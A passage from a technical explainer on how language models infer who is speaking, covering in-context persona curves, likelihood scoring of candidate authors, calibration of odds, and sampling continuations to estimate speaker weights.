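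Bigelow and colleagues put N earlier exchanges in the context, with N ranging from 0 to 128. In each exchange, a user turn asked about a statement and the assistant turn gave the persona's answer. For each N, they drew 100 random sequences of examples, each followed by a random new question, and averaged the probability the model assigned to the persona's answer. They tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which are all small models and much less capable than current ones.

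To push the activations towards the persona, they added a vector at one layer. This vector was the average activations for the persona's answers minus the average activations for the opposite answers. A multiplier m set the strength of the push, and a negative m pushed away from the persona.

### From Bayes' rule to an S-shaped curve

Let c be the persona and c′ its complement, meaning any behaviour that does not fit the persona. As with the diary, the log posterior odds are the log prior odds, here a constant b, plus the difference in log-likelihood. Bigelow and colleagues assume that each example answer that contradicts a hypothesis lowers that hypothesis's log-likelihood by a fixed amount. All N examples agree with c and contradict c′, so the difference grows linearly with N.

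Their discount on this evidence rests on earlier work, which had found that a model's loss on the nth example falls roughly as a power of n. They therefore let the nth example contribute A/n^α. The total is then

$$\sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{A}{n^{\alpha}} \approx \frac{A}{1-\alpha}\,N^{1-\alpha} = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}.$$

The straight-line version of the rule would have α = 0.

The push adds an amount am to the log odds, whatever the context. Passing the total through the sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), which converts log odds to a probability, gives the whole model:

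$$p(\text{persona's answer}) = \sigma\left(b + am + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\right).$$

If b = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, values chosen for easy arithmetic, the evidence is the square root of N.

| Examples (N) | Log odds, no push | Probability, no push | Probability, push of +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| 4 | −2 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| 9 | −1 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| 25 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
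| 36 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| 64 | 4 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

The persona overtakes its complement where the log odds cross zero, at

$$N^* = \left(-\frac{b+am}{\gamma}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)},$$

which is 16 examples without a push. A push of +1 lowers it to 9, and a push of −1 raises it to 25.

Bigelow and colleagues fitted the four numbers a, b, γ and α separately for each persona and model, using 725 averages (25 values of N × 29 strengths of push). The held-out correlation of 0.98 mentioned earlier is for the 8B Llama model. Qwen and Llama-3.1-70B also reached 0.98, though the 70B model adopted the personas after only a few examples. Gemma reached 0.97. For traits that the models already favoured, such as an interest in science, the correlation was 0.87.

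These correlations are weaker evidence than they look. The held-out data were push strengths, left out in groups of about three neighbours, so the model mostly had to fill gaps between strengths it had already fitted and never had to predict a new persona. Many of the averages also lie on a long plateau near 1, and any curve that gets the plateau right will correlate well. Very strong pushes break the pattern, and the answers drift towards 50% regardless of the examples.

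### Other ways to get the same curve

The equation compares one persona with everything else. At N = 0, "everything else" is presumably mostly the Assistant, but the odds don't show how its probability is divided among other characters. The odds also don't establish that the favored persona is a psychopath, because a speaker who contradicts whatever the Assistant would say would give nearly the same answers, and the evidence would support that speaker nearly as strongly.

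Averaging over 100 contexts also hides differences between them. An average of 0.6 could come from 100 contexts at 0.6, or from 60 contexts at 1 and 40 at 0. If the model switched abruptly in each context, but after a different number of examples, the average would still rise in a smooth S-shaped curve. Bigelow and colleagues acknowledge that their model fits averages better than raw data.

A rule with no prior and no hypotheses can also produce a similar curve. If the odds of the persona's answer are (N/16)², the result stays within about six percentage points of the no-push curve in the table. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) systematically compares formulas on seven post-trained models and six datasets, three of them persona sets from the same collection. The average error was 0.163 for a Bayesian formula, 0.160 for a logistic curve,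 and 0.164 and 0.168 for two power laws. Most of the differences were not statistically significant.

The Bayesian formula extrapolated better than its rivals in small models trained on artificial data. When Arora and colleagues fitted the first 5% of each curve and predicted the rest, the formula's error was 0.049, compared with 0.062 for the best rival. They conclude that the models' behavior is compatible with Bayesian inference, but say they haven't proved that the models perform it.

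### What a Yes rate of 0.6 means

Suppose the model answers Yes with probability 0.6. If the sailor always says Yes and nobody else does, the sailor's weight is 0.6. If the sailor says Yes 60% of the time, the weight could be 1. If the sailor says Yes with probability u = 0.9 and everyone else does with probability v = 0.3, the weight is 0.5. Bigelow and colleagues' equation assumes the first case, because it equates the probability of the persona's answer with the probability of the persona.

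That is a strong assumption about people. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) points out that in survey theory, a person's answer is partly random because it depends on which considerations come to mind at that moment. The assumption is also questionable for a Machiavellian, who might well deny being willing to do anything to win.

Arora and colleagues' formula is more flexible because it includes a separate number for how often the persona gives its characteristic answer, and the curve levels off at that value instead of at 1. But if all the examples in the context are characteristic answers, a Bayesian learner will move towards whichever available speaker gives them most reliably. To find out whether a model can represent someone who agrees 60% of the time, researchers would need examples in which the speaker agrees 60% of the time.

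*Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) had 31 models each answer survey questions 20 times as each of 30 real people, based on a description of the person. The answers for the same person were nearly identical, with a standard deviation of 0.21 points on an agree–disagree scale. If a well-specified persona's answers hardly vary, a Yes rate of 0.6 seems more likely to reflect uncertainty about who is speaking than variation within one persona. However, the personas were poor copies of the people, and their average answers correlated with the real respondents' at only 0.05.

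Reading probabilities instead of sampling answers gives different results. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) examined fourteen models that return a probability for every answer option. Averaged over respondents, these probabilities were close to the human distribution, but only 2% to 30% of the variance in answers depended on which respondent the model was simulating. When such a model gives Yes a probability of 0.6, this may mean little more than that 60% of people say Yes. But a mixture over speakers could also make answers depend this little on the respondent if each description fit many different people, so the result doesn't rule out a mixture.

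Asking more questions can reduce some of the uncertainty about a respondent. *Adaptive Elicitation of Latent Information Using Natural Language* (2025) distinguishes this uncertainty from randomness in the respondent's answers. For example, a teacher who had seen a student's answers to a very large set of questions could predict the rest, apart from random slips. Applying this to a model requires looking at its answers jointly. *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (2026) trains a model to predict each answer from the same person's earlier ones, then multiplies the conditional probabilities to get a distribution over whole questionnaires.

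Two questions are enough to see the difference. Say that each has a Yes rate of 0.6 on its own, with the same u and v for both, and that the speaker answers them independently. After a Yes to the first, the probability of Yes to the second is

- 1.00 if the sailor has weight 0.6 and always says Yes, and the others never do
- 0.75 if the sailor has weight 0.5, with u = 0.9 and v = 0.3
- 0.60 if there is only one possible speaker, who says Yes 60% of the time.

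A rise therefore suggests that the first answer carried information about the speaker. But a model that tends to repeat its last answer would produce the same rise. Using a second question that the sailor would answer with No guards against simple repetition, but not against subtler kinds of copying.

### Predicting real people's answers

The persona sets have an answer key, but the personas are not real people. Haller, Vamvas and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs*, used 192 members of the Swiss parliament who had filled in a questionnaire as candidates. They put 60 of a politician's yes/no answers into the context and had the model predict their answer to one of seven further questions about values.

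Always giving the majority's answer would be right 62% of the time. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct got 64%, the 70B version 84% and the 405B version 89%. The 8B and 70B base models did worse than their post-trained versions, at 49% and 55%.

The 8B model here is the same one that closely followed the psychopathy curve in Bigelow and colleagues' work. The two results are compatible because every item in a psychopathy set expresses the same trait, whereas a politician's views on pensions may be only weakly related to their views on state security. A model that fits one-trait personas well may therefore still be unable to infer a particular person from a mixed record.

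Haller and colleagues also found that the models' answers depended on factors unrelated to the politician. The 8B model leaned heavily towards "no", so it was right only 15% of the time on whether digitalisation brings more opportunities than risks, a statement that 89% of the politicians agreed with. The last example in the context had an especially strong effect. When the question was reworded, the 8B model's output was almost as stable with random answers in the context as with the politician's real ones. Examples partly convey the format of the answers, so stable output doesn't show that the model has identified the speaker. In the 405B model, however, real answers improved stability well beyond what random ones achieved.

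### Belief or copying

If a model can match a persona by copying patterns from the examples, it may not need any belief about the speaker to answer. Researchers have studied this question most closely on an artificial task. They place 16 unrelated words on a hidden four-by-four grid and give the model a random walk through it, such as "apple bird milk sand". The model has to predict a neighbour of the current word. The probability that Llama-3.1-8B puts on valid neighbours rises rapidly and reaches about 90% after roughly a thousand words.

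The rise could mean that the model has inferred the grid, but *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (Arditi, 2026) proposes a simpler explanation. An induction circuit is a pair of attention heads, which are components that move information between positions in the text. One head records which word came just before each position. The other finds earlier occurrences of the current word and raises the probability of the words that followed them. In a walk on a grid, those words are always valid neighbours of the current word.

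Disabling the four strongest heads of the second kind, out of the network's 1,024 heads, cut accuracy from about 90% to 60%. Disabling 32 cut it to 40%, while disabling 32 random heads left it at about 85%. The words' internal representations come to form a grid, but Arditi got a similar grid by taking random vectors and adding to each the average of its neighbours. So a grid inside the network is weak evidence that the model uses one.

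*In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, a replication by jackransome, found that the grid plays some role. Removing the three dimensions that held it lowered accuracy from 89% to 70%, while removing three random dimensions had no effect. Disabling 32 copying heads lowered accuracy to 28%, so the model evidently relies mostly on copying. Removing the grid dimensions and disabling the copying heads together lowered accuracy to 20%, close to the 19% expected by chance.

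Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, made two hypotheses compete by interleaving walks on a grid with walks on a ring. They fitted a curve like Bigelow and colleagues', but let its floor and ceiling vary instead of fixing them at 0 and 1. The model needed more context to commit to the grid than to the ring. They attribute this to a prior against complex structures, since the grid has 24 connections and the ring has 16. But with only two structures, the fitted complexity penalty is just the difference between two priors, which any other difference between the grid and the ring could explain.

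Their interventions show that the model's internal state carries a usable preference for one structure. Copying the final word's activations at a late layer from a grid context into a ring context transferred 99% of the preference for grid neighbours. The model then favoured even grid connections that had never appeared in the ring context. This does not rule out copying, because the activations came from a long walk on the grid, where the model could have seen those connections. Adding a single average "grid minus ring" vector provides better evidence. It recovered 45% of the preference, while control vectors did almost nothing, but it had much less effect on the unseen connections. Kowalyshyn and colleagues conclude that the model infers structure and copies in parallel.

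The persona questions are harder to answer by copying, because the statements are new and the persona's answer is No as often as Yes. A model could still find the most similar earlier statement and reuse its answer. This can be tested by using examples that are unlike the question. If a sailor's answers about ropes and weather change the model's answer to a question about bedtime, the model is probably not just reusing the answer to the most similar statement.

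### Answers and actions

Even a questionnaire that measures belief correctly does so through what the speaker says. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) separates stated belief, the answer to a question, from behaviour, the choice of an action that implies a position. The study measured both before and after giving models a long context. After debates on moral dilemmas and safety questions, GPT-5 changed 54.7% of its stated positions and 40.6% of its actions, while Claude 4 Sonnet changed 24.9% of its stated positions and 40.0% of its actions. The models were arguing as themselves, so these figures aren't weights on personas, but they show that the same context can change answers and actions by different amounts.

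The gap between self-report and behaviour also appears without a debate. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, built a questionnaire around habits specific to chatbots, such as unsolicited disclaimers. The models' answers correlated with human ratings of their actual writing at only 0.09. A poor match between questions and behaviour does not fully explain the gap, because *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) found that agreement with a statement poorly predicted choices even in scenarios derived from that statement.

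*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) found a closer link between a model's answers and its behaviour when the questions concerned one specific behaviour and the task followed in the same conversation. Across 11 models, the correlation was 0.40 on tasks involving risk, honesty and sycophancy (going along with others' opinions). When the questions and the task were in separate conversations, only two models kept a clearly positive link. Describing a character to the model made its answers more consistent between conversations, but did not restore the link in any model that had lost it. A persona can therefore change how a model describes itself with little effect on its behaviour.

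The link between a model's interview answers and the text it generates later in the same conversation is partly an effect of the measurement. Like any other sampled text, an answer shifts the model's implicit weights over possible speakers, so diary entries generated after the interview no longer reflect the original weights. To compare the answers with the entries, a tester has to run the interview and generate the entries separately, each from a fresh copy of the passage.

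## Scoring a text under descriptions of candidate speakers

Unlike an interview, likelihood scoring does not require the model to answer questions. The tester describes the diary's author to the model, once for each candidate, and measures how well the model predicts the passage after each description. If the passage is more probable after "a retired sailor" than after "a teacher", that is evidence for the sailor.

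### The procedure

1. Write a description for each candidate, such as "The following is from the diary of a retired sailor." Keep the frame the same, so that only the person changes.
2. Place the description before the passage, run the model over both, and add up the log probabilities of the passage's tokens, leaving out those of the description.
3. Add the logarithm of the candidate's prior.
4. Exponentiate the totals and divide each by their sum.

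With d_c for the description of candidate c and x₁ to x_n for the tokens of the passage, the score before normalising is

$$\log p(c) + \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(x_t \mid d_c, x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

Step 2 produces log-likelihoods such as the diary's −100, −102 and −104, which steps 3 and 4 convert into weights of 0.73, 0.25 and 0.02. The model scores the same words under every candidate description, so an odd spelling or a rare name lowers all the scores by about the same amount, and its effect mostly cancels. The tester needs the model's probabilities for a text the model did not generate, which are available from open-weight models but not through a chat window.

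### Scoring the description instead

The tester can also reverse the calculation by giving the model the diary, adding "The author is", and computing the probability of each description as the next phrase. This is close to asking the model who wrote the text, but the probability of a phrase depends on its wording as well as on whether it is true.

Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, trace the fault to how a model divides its probability among all possible strings, including those with the same meaning. One example asks what a person should use to submerge himself in water. "Whirlpool bath" is the only sensible option listed, but the model gives much of the probability to "bathtub", which is not listed. Short, common descriptions of a diarist likewise have an advantage over long, unusual ones.

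The usual correction is to subtract the log probability that the description has without the text. Suppose the model gives these values:

| | "a teacher" | "a retired sailor" |
|---|---|---|
| Log probability after the diary | −4 | −7 |
| Log probability without the diary | −7 | −12 |
| Difference | 3 | 5 |

The uncorrected figures favour the teacher by 3 nats, or 20 to 1, but only because "a teacher" is the commoner phrase. The diary raised the sailor's probability more, and after the correction the sailor leads by 2 nats. This is the same lead as in the original example, as Bayes' rule requires:

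$$\log p(d_c \mid x) - \log p(d_c) = \log p(x \mid d_c) - \log p(x).$$

The last term is the same for every candidate, so the corrected score ranks candidates in the same order as likelihood scoring, provided the model's probabilities are consistent in both directions. The correction removes the prior probability of the phrase, so the tester still has to add a prior for the person.

Holtzman and colleagues found that a model's estimates for a phrase with no context vary wildly. They therefore compute the second log probability after a short lead-in, which here would be "The author is". On a set of school science questions, the correction raised the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 model from 33% to 58%, while dividing by the number of tokens raised it to 44%. On a test of choosing how a passage continues, the correction lowered accuracy from 58% to 54%, while dividing by the number of tokens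 raised it to 77%.

Scoring the text is also less sensitive than scoring the labels to how the tester words the labels. Min, Lewis and colleagues (2021), in *Noisy Channel Language Model Prompting for Few-Shot Text Classification*, compared the two methods on eleven classification tasks using GPT-2, a small early model. When classifying news by topic, with four wordings of the labels and no worked examples, corrected label scoring averaged 60% accuracy and fell to 44% with the worst wording. Text scoring averaged 62% and fell only to 60%. However, text scoring did worse than uncorrected label scoring at sorting questions by the type of answer they call for.

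### Likelihoods and real authors

Hu, Zheng and Huang (2024), in *A Bayesian Approach to Harnessing the Power of LLMs in Authorship Attribution*, applied likelihood scoring to real writers. Instead of a description, each prompt contained one sample of a candidate's writing, followed by the sentence "Here is the text from the same author:" and the unknown text. They gave all candidates equal priors and drew ten authors at random in each of 100 trials. Llama-3-70B, a base model that is now long outdated, identified the right author in 85% of trials on film reviews and 82% on blog posts. With fifty film reviewers, it was right 76% of the time. The chat version, when asked to name the author, was right 31% of the time on the reviews and 22% on the blogs.

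Some of this accuracy may come from subject matter, however, since a reviewer may keep returning to the same kind of film and a blogger to the same hobby. Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues (2025), in *LLM One-Shot Style Transfer for Authorship Attribution and Verification*, tried to separate style from topic. They first had a model rewrite every text in as dry and neutral a style as possible. A base model then saw the neutral and original versions of a candidate's text, followed by the neutral version of the unknown text, and had to predict the unknown text's original version. The neutral version already contains most of the content, so the model is largely predicting style. The score is the average log probability per token of the unknown text's original version.

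On all three collections of fiction, this score, computed with base models of 4 and 8 billion parameters, beat a network trained specifically to compare writing styles. Miralles-González and colleagues ran a related test of whether two texts share an author. When they left out the neutral versions, performance fell sharply on texts with unrelated topics but hardly changed on texts whose topic reveals the author.

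Whether topic should count depends on what the tester wants to know. Sailors do write about the sea more than teachers do, so a model weighing up who wrote a diary ought to use the subject. But a description such as "a retired sailor" raises the probability of every nautical word, and a teacher's account of a ferry trip could easily score best under it. Bayes' rule can keep the two kinds of evidence apart:

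$$p(c \mid x) \propto p(c \mid \text{content})\; p(x \mid \text{content}, c).$$

The neutral rewrite isolates the second factor. A tester who uses it has to include the topic evidence in the prior, since equal priors would discard that evidence.

These experiments used samples of writing, which carry more information than a description. Habib, Adewumi and colleagues (2026), in *Author Representation Strategies for Zero-Shot Authorship Attribution*, compared the two by asking small open models to choose among ten bloggers. The best accuracy was 43% with a sample of each blogger's writing and 33% with a description that a model had written from that sample, a difference of only three texts out of 30. The prompt used to produce the descriptions mattered at least as much. With the same authorship question, the model Mixtral got 8 of the 30 right using descriptions from a prompt labelled "discriminative"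 and 2 using descriptions from one labelled "linguistic", where random guessing would average 3. Habib and colleagues asked the models for a name and did not compute likelihoods, but a description that omits what sets a person apart will make either method less accurate.

### Likelihood ratios in PICLe

Authorship scoring compares candidate speakers for the same text, so p(x) cancels. PICLe, the method of Choi and Li introduced earlier, compares different texts to find the statements that best convey a given persona to the model, so p(x) matters a great deal.

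Choi and Li compared each statement's log-likelihood under a persona-trained copy of the model with its log-likelihood under the original. When they ranked statements by the copy's likelihood alone, the model gave the persona's answer 72% of the time, less often than with three random statements (80%). For an interest in literature, that ranking picked bland sentences such as "Books are an important part of my life," which are probable whoever is writing. Subtracting the original model's log-likelihood corrects for this, just as subtracting the description's log probability does in reverse scoring.

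The difference is a sum over tokens, so longer statements can accumulate a larger one, and the statements PICLe chose were long. The trained copy's training statements also included ones the persona would reject, so it learned the persona's subjects more than its opinions. When Choi and Li restricted both the training and the choice of examples to statements the persona would accept, PICLe reached 93.1%, but random examples reached 91.5%. Choosing statements the persona agrees with therefore provided most of the gain that had come from the likelihood ratio.

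### A fixed dictionary of personas

With a long enough list of candidates, a tester can hope to cover most people who might be speaking. Wang, Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Adaptive Querying with AI Persona Priors*, used a dictionary of 2,058 personas, each based on the survey answers of a real American. For every persona and each of 91 questions about values, they had GPT-5-mini estimate the probabilities of four possible answers. They did this once, in advance. When a new person answers a question, the update takes one multiplication per persona:

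$$p(c \mid y_1, \dots, y_k) \propto p(c) \prod_{i=1}^{k} p(y_i \mid c).$$

The predicted probability of the next answer is the average of the personas' probabilities for that answer, weighted by these weights. This is the mixture formula with survey answers in place of tokens. The product assumes that a person's answers are independent once the persona is known.

Wang and colleagues learned the prior from about 70,000 real respondents. Starting from initial weights, they computed each respondent's posterior, averaged these posteriors to get a new prior, and repeated. Personas that resemble hardly anyone end up with almost no weight. When they merged the dictionary into 200 typical personas, predictions stayed about as good. The weights therefore summarize a respondent's views, and a high weight on one of the 2,058 individuals doesn't show that the respondent resembles that individual in detail.

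### Why the odds come out too large

Suppose the log probability of each token in a diary passage is on average 0.05 nats higher under the sailor's description than under the teacher's, an advantage of about 5% per token. Over 200 tokens, less than a page, the difference adds up to 10 nats. With equal priors, the odds in favor of the sailor are then e¹⁰, or about 22,000 to 1. Giving each token half as much weight reduces the odds about 150-fold, to e⁵, or about 148 to 1.

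Hu and colleagues give an example in which a film review has a log probability of −958.41 after one candidate's sample and −964.51 after another's. The totals differ by less than one percent, but the odds are about 450 to 1 in favor of the first candidate. If odds like these were typical and accurate, the method would almost never be wrong, but it was wrong in 15 out of 100 trials. We can't tell from one example whether such odds are typical, and Hu and colleagues report accuracy without measuring calibration.

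The odds can be too large because the description is slightly wrong about the person, and wrong in the same way from one token to the next. If the description gave exactly the right distribution for the candidate, the odds would be correct, however large. Dependence between neighbouring words is not the cause, because each token's probability already takes the earlier tokens into account. Suppose the diarist is a teacher who happens to write short sentences, and the model gives short sentences a higher probability under the sailor description. If every full stop favours the sailor by 0.3 nats, 33 of them add up to about 10 nats, although a human reader would treat them as evidence of a single habit. If the model fully adapted to the habit after the first few sentences, later full stops would be likely under both descriptions and would add little to the sum, but models adapt only partly.

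Wang and colleagues deliberately produced a severe case by changing each persona's answer probabilities to 90% on its most likely answer, with the rest split equally among the other three. One unexpected answer then lowers a persona's weight by a factor of 27 relative to a persona that predicted it. The average loss on held-out questions (the negative logarithmic score, so lower is better) rose from 1.03 after five answers to 1.47 after 86. Giving all four answers equal probability would score 1.39, so the accumulated evidence had made the predictions worse than that. The posterior had settled early on one unsuitable persona, and later answers could not correct it.

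A common approach is to divide the log-likelihood by the number of tokens. This makes scores comparable between texts of different lengths and doesn't change how the candidates rank for a single text. But the resulting scores don't give a posterior over candidates, because a lead of 0.05 nats per token becomes odds of 1.05 to 1 regardless of the text's length.

A better approach is to fit a discount λ on texts whose authors are known:

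$$p_\lambda(c \mid x) \propto p(c)\, p(x \mid d_c)^{\lambda}.$$

Plain Bayes has λ = 1, and dividing by length sets λ = 1/n. Suppose the leading candidate for a 200-token diary is typically ahead by 10 nats and is the real author 90% of the time. Odds of 9 to 1 correspond to 2.2 nats, so λ should be about 2.2/10 = 0.22, as if the 200 tokens carried the evidence of 44. In practice, one would choose the λ that gives the best average logarithmic score on texts similar in length and kind to those being scored. In Bigelow and colleagues' equation, evidence grows more slowly than the number of examples, which amounts to a discount that increases with length.

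A discount shrinks every lead by the same factor, so it cannot correct a lead that points to the wrong person or help when a few tokens produce most of the lead. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who's Behind the Text?*, identified which company's AI had written a text by training a small add-on to a base model for each company and comparing the likelihoods. They capped how much each token could add to a company's lead over each rival. The cap raised accuracy from 78% to 83% on texts from newer versions of the companies' models.

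According to *Language Models in the Loop* (2022), fitting a discount requires texts with known authors, as do the standard recalibration methods. There may be no such texts for an invented character. Where they do exist, the discount makes the readout more accurate about who wrote them, but not necessarily about the model. If a model really treats the passage as 22,000 to 1 for the sailor, practically all its continuations will be in the sailor's voice, and the undiscounted figure is the right measure of its implicit weights.

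### Choosing the prior

The discount also determines how much the prior matters. The sailor's prior is 0.2 and the teacher's is 0.5, which puts the sailor 0.92 nats behind. That difference is negligible compared with a lead of 10 nats but large compared with a lead of 2.2.

Equal priors, which both Hu and colleagues and Min and colleagues use, are a reasonable default when a tester has drawn the candidates at random. The prior that Wang and colleagues learned describes a population of survey respondents. A tester measuring a model's implicit distribution wants the model's own prior, but can't read it directly from the output. The probability of the phrase "a retired sailor" can't be used as the prior for that speaker, since it depends on how often people write those words.

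### Whether the described sailor is the model's own sailor

Likelihood scoring rests on an assumption that is easy to miss. It takes the model's predictions after the words "a retired sailor" to be the same as those of the sailor who forms part of the mixture when nobody has mentioned sailors. But a description is itself text, which the model can treat as evidence about the author. In a mixture, the likelihood after a description is

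$$p(x \mid d_c) = \sum_{c'} p(x \mid c')\, p(c' \mid d_c).$$

Hu and colleagues derive this equation for their writing samples and then assume that a sample identifies its author with certainty, which leaves one term in the sum. That assumption is more plausible for a page of someone's own prose than for a three-word phrase like "a retired sailor", which fits thousands of sailors as well as novelists who write in a sailor's voice.

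Vague descriptions limit how far a text can shift the odds between them. Suppose the sailor's description leaves a 10% chance that the author is really the teacher, and the teacher's description leaves a 10% chance that it is the sailor. Under either description, an ideal model would soon infer from a nautical diary that a sailor wrote it, so the odds between the two descriptions can never exceed 0.9 to 0.1, or 9 to 1, however long the diary is. The scores would then understate how strongly the diary points to the sailor. A tester can check for this by plotting the lead token by token. If the lead levels off, the model is treating the description as a hint that the text can override, and if it keeps growing, the model is treating the description as settled.

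Some evidence suggests that naming a persona does not always evoke it. When Choi and Li told a chat version of Llama 2 to assume a persona, giving only the persona's name, it gave the persona's answers 54% of the time, compared with 66% with no instruction. A one-sentence description written by the model raised this to 75%, and three random examples raised it to 80%. Some of the personas were malicious, and a chat model may not adopt those readily, so the drop from 66% to 54% may partly reflect its training. The test also used yes/no answers, and likelihoods of whole passages might behave differently.

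The mixture formula allows a more direct check with only one more run of the model, without any description. The unprompted likelihood must equal the weighted sum over all candidates. For the diary, this sum is 0.273 × e⁻¹⁰⁰, so the unprompted log-likelihood should be about −101.3. Suppose the model gives −104 instead. The sailor's term alone, 0.2 × e⁻¹⁰⁰, would then be 11 times the total likelihood, which is impossible because no term can exceed the sum. Either the described sailor is not part of the model's mixture, or its prior is at most e⁻⁴, about 0.02. Each further text gives another upper limit on the prior.

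For this comparison, the run without a speaker description needs a neutral frame, such as "The following is from a diary." Otherwise part of the gain comes from information about the kind of text rather than about the speaker. Miralles-González and colleagues saw this effect when they compared scores with and without an example of the candidate's writing. The gain was much larger in the first few tokens than later, apparently because the task was not yet clear without an example. Subtracting the score obtained with another writer's example worked better than subtracting the score obtained with no example, even when only one such example was used.

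Wording is another source of error. When Hu and colleagues left out the sentence linking the sample to the unknown text, accuracy on the film reviews fell from 85% to 70%, but four different versions of that sentence all gave between 83% and 87%. Wording seems to matter more in descriptions of people. In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how changing one of 57 attributes in a persona prompt, such as tolerance for risk, shifts a model's choice between two answers. They then reworded the prompt and tried to predict the shifts again. In all six models, the relationship learned from the old wording predicted the shifts less well than one relearned on the new wording.

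Writing several descriptions of each candidate is a sensible precaution, but the tester must then decide how to combine their scores. If a text has a log-probability of −100 under one description of the sailor and −106 under another, the average of the logarithms is −103, while the logarithm of the average probability is −100.7. A teacher who scores −102 would therefore rank above the sailor if the tester averages the logarithms, but below him if the tester averages the probabilities. Averaging the logarithms is appropriate if the descriptions are noisy measurements of the same sailor, and averaging the probabilities if they describe two kinds of sailor who are equally likely in advance.

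### When the author is not on the list

The same unprompted run can show that a candidate is missing. If the diary's unprompted log-likelihood were −95, the three candidates together would account for only 0.2% of the diary's probability, and nearly all the weight would belong to someone else, perhaps a lighthouse keeper. Normalising over only the listed candidates would hide this.

Ko and colleagues used a version of this check. They trained add-ons for GPT, Claude and Gemini, and returned "None" if no add-on predicted a text better than the base model. For Falcon3 and Granite, two models with no reported link to these families, the answer was "None" for 68% and 75% of texts. But for seven recent models by Chinese companies, which also weren't among the candidates, it was "None" for at most 0.4% of each model's texts. For instance, the method attributed 91% of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's texts to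 GPT. Ko and colleagues treat this as a sign of resemblance, but the attributions are wrong about who wrote the texts. So a missing author is easy to detect only if their writing doesn't resemble any candidate's.

A tester can instead set a minimum score for accepting any candidate. On a set of fan fiction where the true author was sometimes not among the candidates, Miralles-González and colleagues standardised the scores within each text and chose the threshold on a small held-out sample. Their best model was right 75% of the time, against 59% for the network trained to compare styles. In their related test of whether two texts share an author, thresholds chosen on one kind of writing usually worked less well on another, in one case much less well.

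The persona dictionary has the same problem, since none of the real respondents is in it. For simulated respondents drawn from the dictionary, predictions kept improving through all 86 available questions. With one fixed sequence of questions, predictions for real people were best after 20 answers, with a loss of 0.977, and the loss rose to 0.998 after all 86. More answers narrow the choice among the listed personas, which can make predictions worse if none of those personas is right.

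### Base and post-trained likelihoods

A base model learned to predict text by all kinds of people, so its likelihoods are the natural ones to use, and post-training changes them. In Hu and colleagues' tests on film reviews, the base version of Llama-3-8B identified 82% of authors and the chat version 69%. For the 70B model, the figures were 85% and 79%. Training a model to reply as the Assistant evidently makes it worse at telling other writers apart, though the larger model's accuracy fell less.

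If post-training only scaled all persona evidence by the same factor, a fitted discount would undo the change. Zhou and colleagues tested a closely related idea on seven pairs of base and post-trained models. A single multiplier accounted for 64% to 79% of the squared size of the persona effects after training. Separate multipliers for each attribute and type of question predicted effects on new questions significantly better than the single multiplier in two of the seven pairs. In one of these, OLMo-3, the first stage of post-training strengthened most effects but weakened the effect of the persona's gender on all three types of question.

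Scores from a base model therefore cannot simply replace scores from the chatbot built on it. To measure a deployed model's implicit distribution over speakers, a tester has to score the text with that model and compare each candidate with the Assistant as well as with the other candidates. Corrections learned on another model are unlikely to help. When Zhou and colleagues applied one pair's multipliers to another pair and adjusted only their overall strength, the predictions were worse than with a single multiplier in 40 of 42 cases.

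## Sampling continuations and counting the characters that appear

The tester samples continuations of the diary without describing any candidate writer, then counts how often each character seems to be the one writing. This avoids a problem with likelihood scoring, which needs a description of each candidate even though the described sailor may not be the one the model would produce unprompted.

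1. Fix the context and add nothing that hints at a candidate.
2. Draw many continuations, each from a fresh copy of the context, at temperature 1 and without truncation (both settings are explained below).
3. Assign each continuation to a candidate or to "none of these".
4. Report every share with its error, including the share for "none of these".

The shares estimate the next-speaker weights. In an ideal mixture they should match the posterior, even though the author of each continuation becomes clear only gradually. In the diary example, where "deck" comes up 7.6% of the time, the sailor's average weight after one word is 0.076 × 0.96 + 0.924 × 0.71 ≈ 0.73, the same as before the word. The average also stays the same after every later word. If the continuations are long enough for the author to become clear, about 73% of them should be the sailor's.

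With n independent continuations and a share p, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

which for 100 continuations and a share of 0.4 is about 0.05. Halving it takes 400 continuations. A candidate with a true share of 3% has a 5% chance of never appearing in 100 continuations, so a count of zero rules out only shares above about 3%.

The formula fails if the continuations are not independent. Suppose a tester draws ten continuations from each of ten diaries, and all ten continuations of each diary have the same speaker. The tester then has only ten independent observations, and the error for a share of 0.4 is 0.15. The usual remedy is to estimate the error by resampling whole diaries instead of single continuations.

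### Deciding who is speaking

Human readers do not always agree, although they are the obvious standard. In *CASPER in the Machine* (Brei, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), experts classified the protagonists of 100 short stories on eight pairs of opposites, such as complex or simple. Their Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.56. Deciding whether a character is a sailor or a teacher is probably easier than deciding whether one is complex or simple, but a tester should still measure agreement before treating readers' labels as the truth.

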